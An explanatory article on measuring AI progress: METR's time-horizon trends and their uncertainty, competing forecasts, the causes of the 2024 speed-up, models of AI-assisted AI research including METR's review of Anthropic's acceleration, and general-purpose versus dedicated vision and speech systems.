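As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, nobody has built a benchmark that is easy enough for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and hard enough for its recent successors. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The easiest contains 66 small pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest contains research problems that keep an expert busy for about eight hours. METR then fits this formula to each model's results:

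chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the same S-curve function as in Ho and colleagues' formula, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the chance of success is *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). A model with a 16-hour horizon then succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks.

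The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. Over a year, the horizon grows about threefold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

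Estimates of the size of the speed-up also vary, and the evidence for any one of them is much weaker than the evidence that progress sped up at all. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to October 2024 in METR's data and puts it at 40%. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four would be a speed-up of 75%. METR's January figures imply that progress since 2024 was more than twice as fast as the average for the whole series.

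METR's chart is least reliable for the newest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If a model succeeds on about half of 31 tasks, chance alone could move its score by about 18 percentage points either way. With β at 1, that would roughly double or halve its horizon, a change as large as three or four months of recent progress. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Globaia puts the longest horizon on the chart in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours.

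A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. They also describe a comparison between AI agents and human experts on machine learning research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

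### Two S-curves that look like one exponential

Ge and colleagues think the recent rise may be temporary. They split a model's time horizon into what it can do without reasoning and what reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base depends on factors like the model's size and training data, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The two γs set how much each part counts. In the version Ge and colleagues prefer, each part follows its own S-curve over time. When they fitted it to METR's data, the base improved fastest around 21 November 2024, and reasoning was predicted to improve fastest around 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

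The 2026 date is an extrapolation, because the newest model in the paper's data came out in November 2025, more than six months earlier. The fit also gives little reason to believe in two separate S-curves. Its average squared error is 204, compared with 27 for the single S-curve, which has fewer adjustable parameters.

The two forecasts differ most for models released after July 2026. Ge and colleagues predict that the horizons of these models will gradually stop growing, whereas they would keep doubling every few months if METR's trend continues. But the forecasts diverge at about the length where METR can no longer measure horizons reliably, so researchers will need more tasks that last days or weeks to tell which is right. They could also test new models with reasoning switched off, because if Ge and colleagues are right, those scores should have been rising more and more slowly since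 late 2024.

The Epoch index provides an indirect test in the meantime. It rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so it should flatten if horizons level off. It hadn't flattened by September 2026, but two months is too short to rule out a slowdown that had just begun.

### Computing, methods and reasoning

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that companies have increased the computing they use to train leading models four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth helps explain why models improve, but not why they began to improve faster in 2024, unless it also sped up then. There is little public information about how much computing companies have used for training since 2024.

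Better methods could explain a speed-up, but estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study which found that, each year, initial training on text needs only a third as much computing to reach the same ability. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times less computing each year. Another study found a yearly gain of 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If many new methods bring gains only in very large training runs, discovering methods faster will help little until companies have the computing to use them.

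Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of six each year, but the factor could be anywhere from one to fifty. They measured how much capability extra computing adds by comparing models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way, and credited the rest of the improvement over time to methods. The estimate depends heavily on which models they used for this comparison. The yearly factor is 4 with Meta's Llama 2 models and 20 with its Llama 3.1 models, and they can't explain the difference. All these figures are averages over long periods, so they don't show whether methods improved faster after 2024.

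Reasoning training is the best-supported explanation for the change. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and Epoch finds that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning models, but the data are noisy enough that the estimate could be off by that much.

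However, the choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the speed-up. Ho and colleagues think their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning, where this training should help most. An index with more speech, image and household tasks might have shown a smaller speed-up or none.

### AI that helps to improve AI

More capable models can help researchers find better methods, which in turn produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without any more researchers or computing. In their model, that happens when this product is greater than 1:

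return to research × extra research per index point × index points from better methods

The return to research is how fast methods improve divided by how fast research effort grows. They set it at 1 because the efficiency of methods and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of methods adds about 7 points to the Epoch index, which makes the last factor 6.5 on the logarithmic scale they use. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

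To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain, and the engineers probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

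The threshold is uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than methods improve, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. But the productivity gain from each index point seems to be rising too.

Steps that AI can't yet do may limit the speed-up. If a project needs 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 hours. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out in a post discussing this figure that engineers may test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

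AI can speed up research even when the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached that point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. There was reason to want an outside check, because METR (2026) had concluded in May that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its case about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey about how people used Anthropic's models.

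METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the main measurement, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

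METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

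Anthropic's staff also said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. That is close to the gain that would have met Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The newest model presumably also scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more index points.

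Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

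METR's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's steady 14 points a year. Epoch follows the best released models from all companies, while METR studied one company and included three unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. If the doubling is real and lasts, Epoch's line should bend upwards once Anthropic and its competitors release models of this kind.

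### General-purpose models and dedicated systems

The speed-up since 2024 is clearest in software, mathematics and reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues warn that abilities useful for improving AI could advance quickly while those that matter to the rest of the economy don't.

There is some evidence of fast progress elsewhere. Margondai and colleagues report that METR found broadly similar doubling times across nine areas. They also describe GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals judged the best 2025 model's work to be at least as good as a human expert's in just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the share for the previous year's models. Two generations of models are too few to show whether the pace has changed.

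A higher score on the Epoch index also doesn't guarantee better vision. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at programming than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. METR's evidence of a doubling comes entirely from Claude models, so it is a particularly poor guide to progress in image labelling.

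Dedicated systems, such as the image network EVA-02, still do best on the standard tests of image labelling and speech recognition. Progress on both tasks has sped up far less than the Epoch index, if at all. GPT-5.4 is not clearly better than GPT-4o at labelling photographs. Error rates on short English recordings have fallen only modestly faster since 2023 than speech error rates did before. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may hide some progress.

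General-purpose models have an advantage when the task changes often or has too few examples to train on. A shop that wants to sort customers' photographs by a new kind of damage can describe the damage to a general-purpose model in a sentence, while EVA-02 would need labelled pictures and more training. EVA-02 can also lose its lead on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Whether a company should switch depends on how many items it has to process and what each mistake costs. In an invented example, a dedicated image labeller costs $50,000 to build and 10 cents per thousand photographs to run, while a general-purpose model costs nothing to set up and $2 per thousand to run. On these prices alone, the general-purpose model is cheaper for up to about 26 million photographs. But it might also make about 14 more mistakes per hundred photographs, the gap between GPT-5.4 (22.4% wrong) and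 EVA-02 (8.6%) on ImageNet's corrected labels. If each mistake costs 10 cents to correct, the extra mistakes cost about seven times as much as the extra computing, and the dedicated system becomes cheaper after about 3 million photographs.

General-purpose models can also contribute to narrow tasks by writing software for them. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, gives AI agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and lets them learn from repeated feedback. In 19 of the tasks, agents design and tune search methods for optimisation problems, the family that includes scheduling. A scheduling program written this way would be ordinary narrow software that a company could run every night without using the general-purpose model again. Seed reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025, but this trend covers less than a year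 of models, and the team left out tasks that are difficult mainly because of vision.
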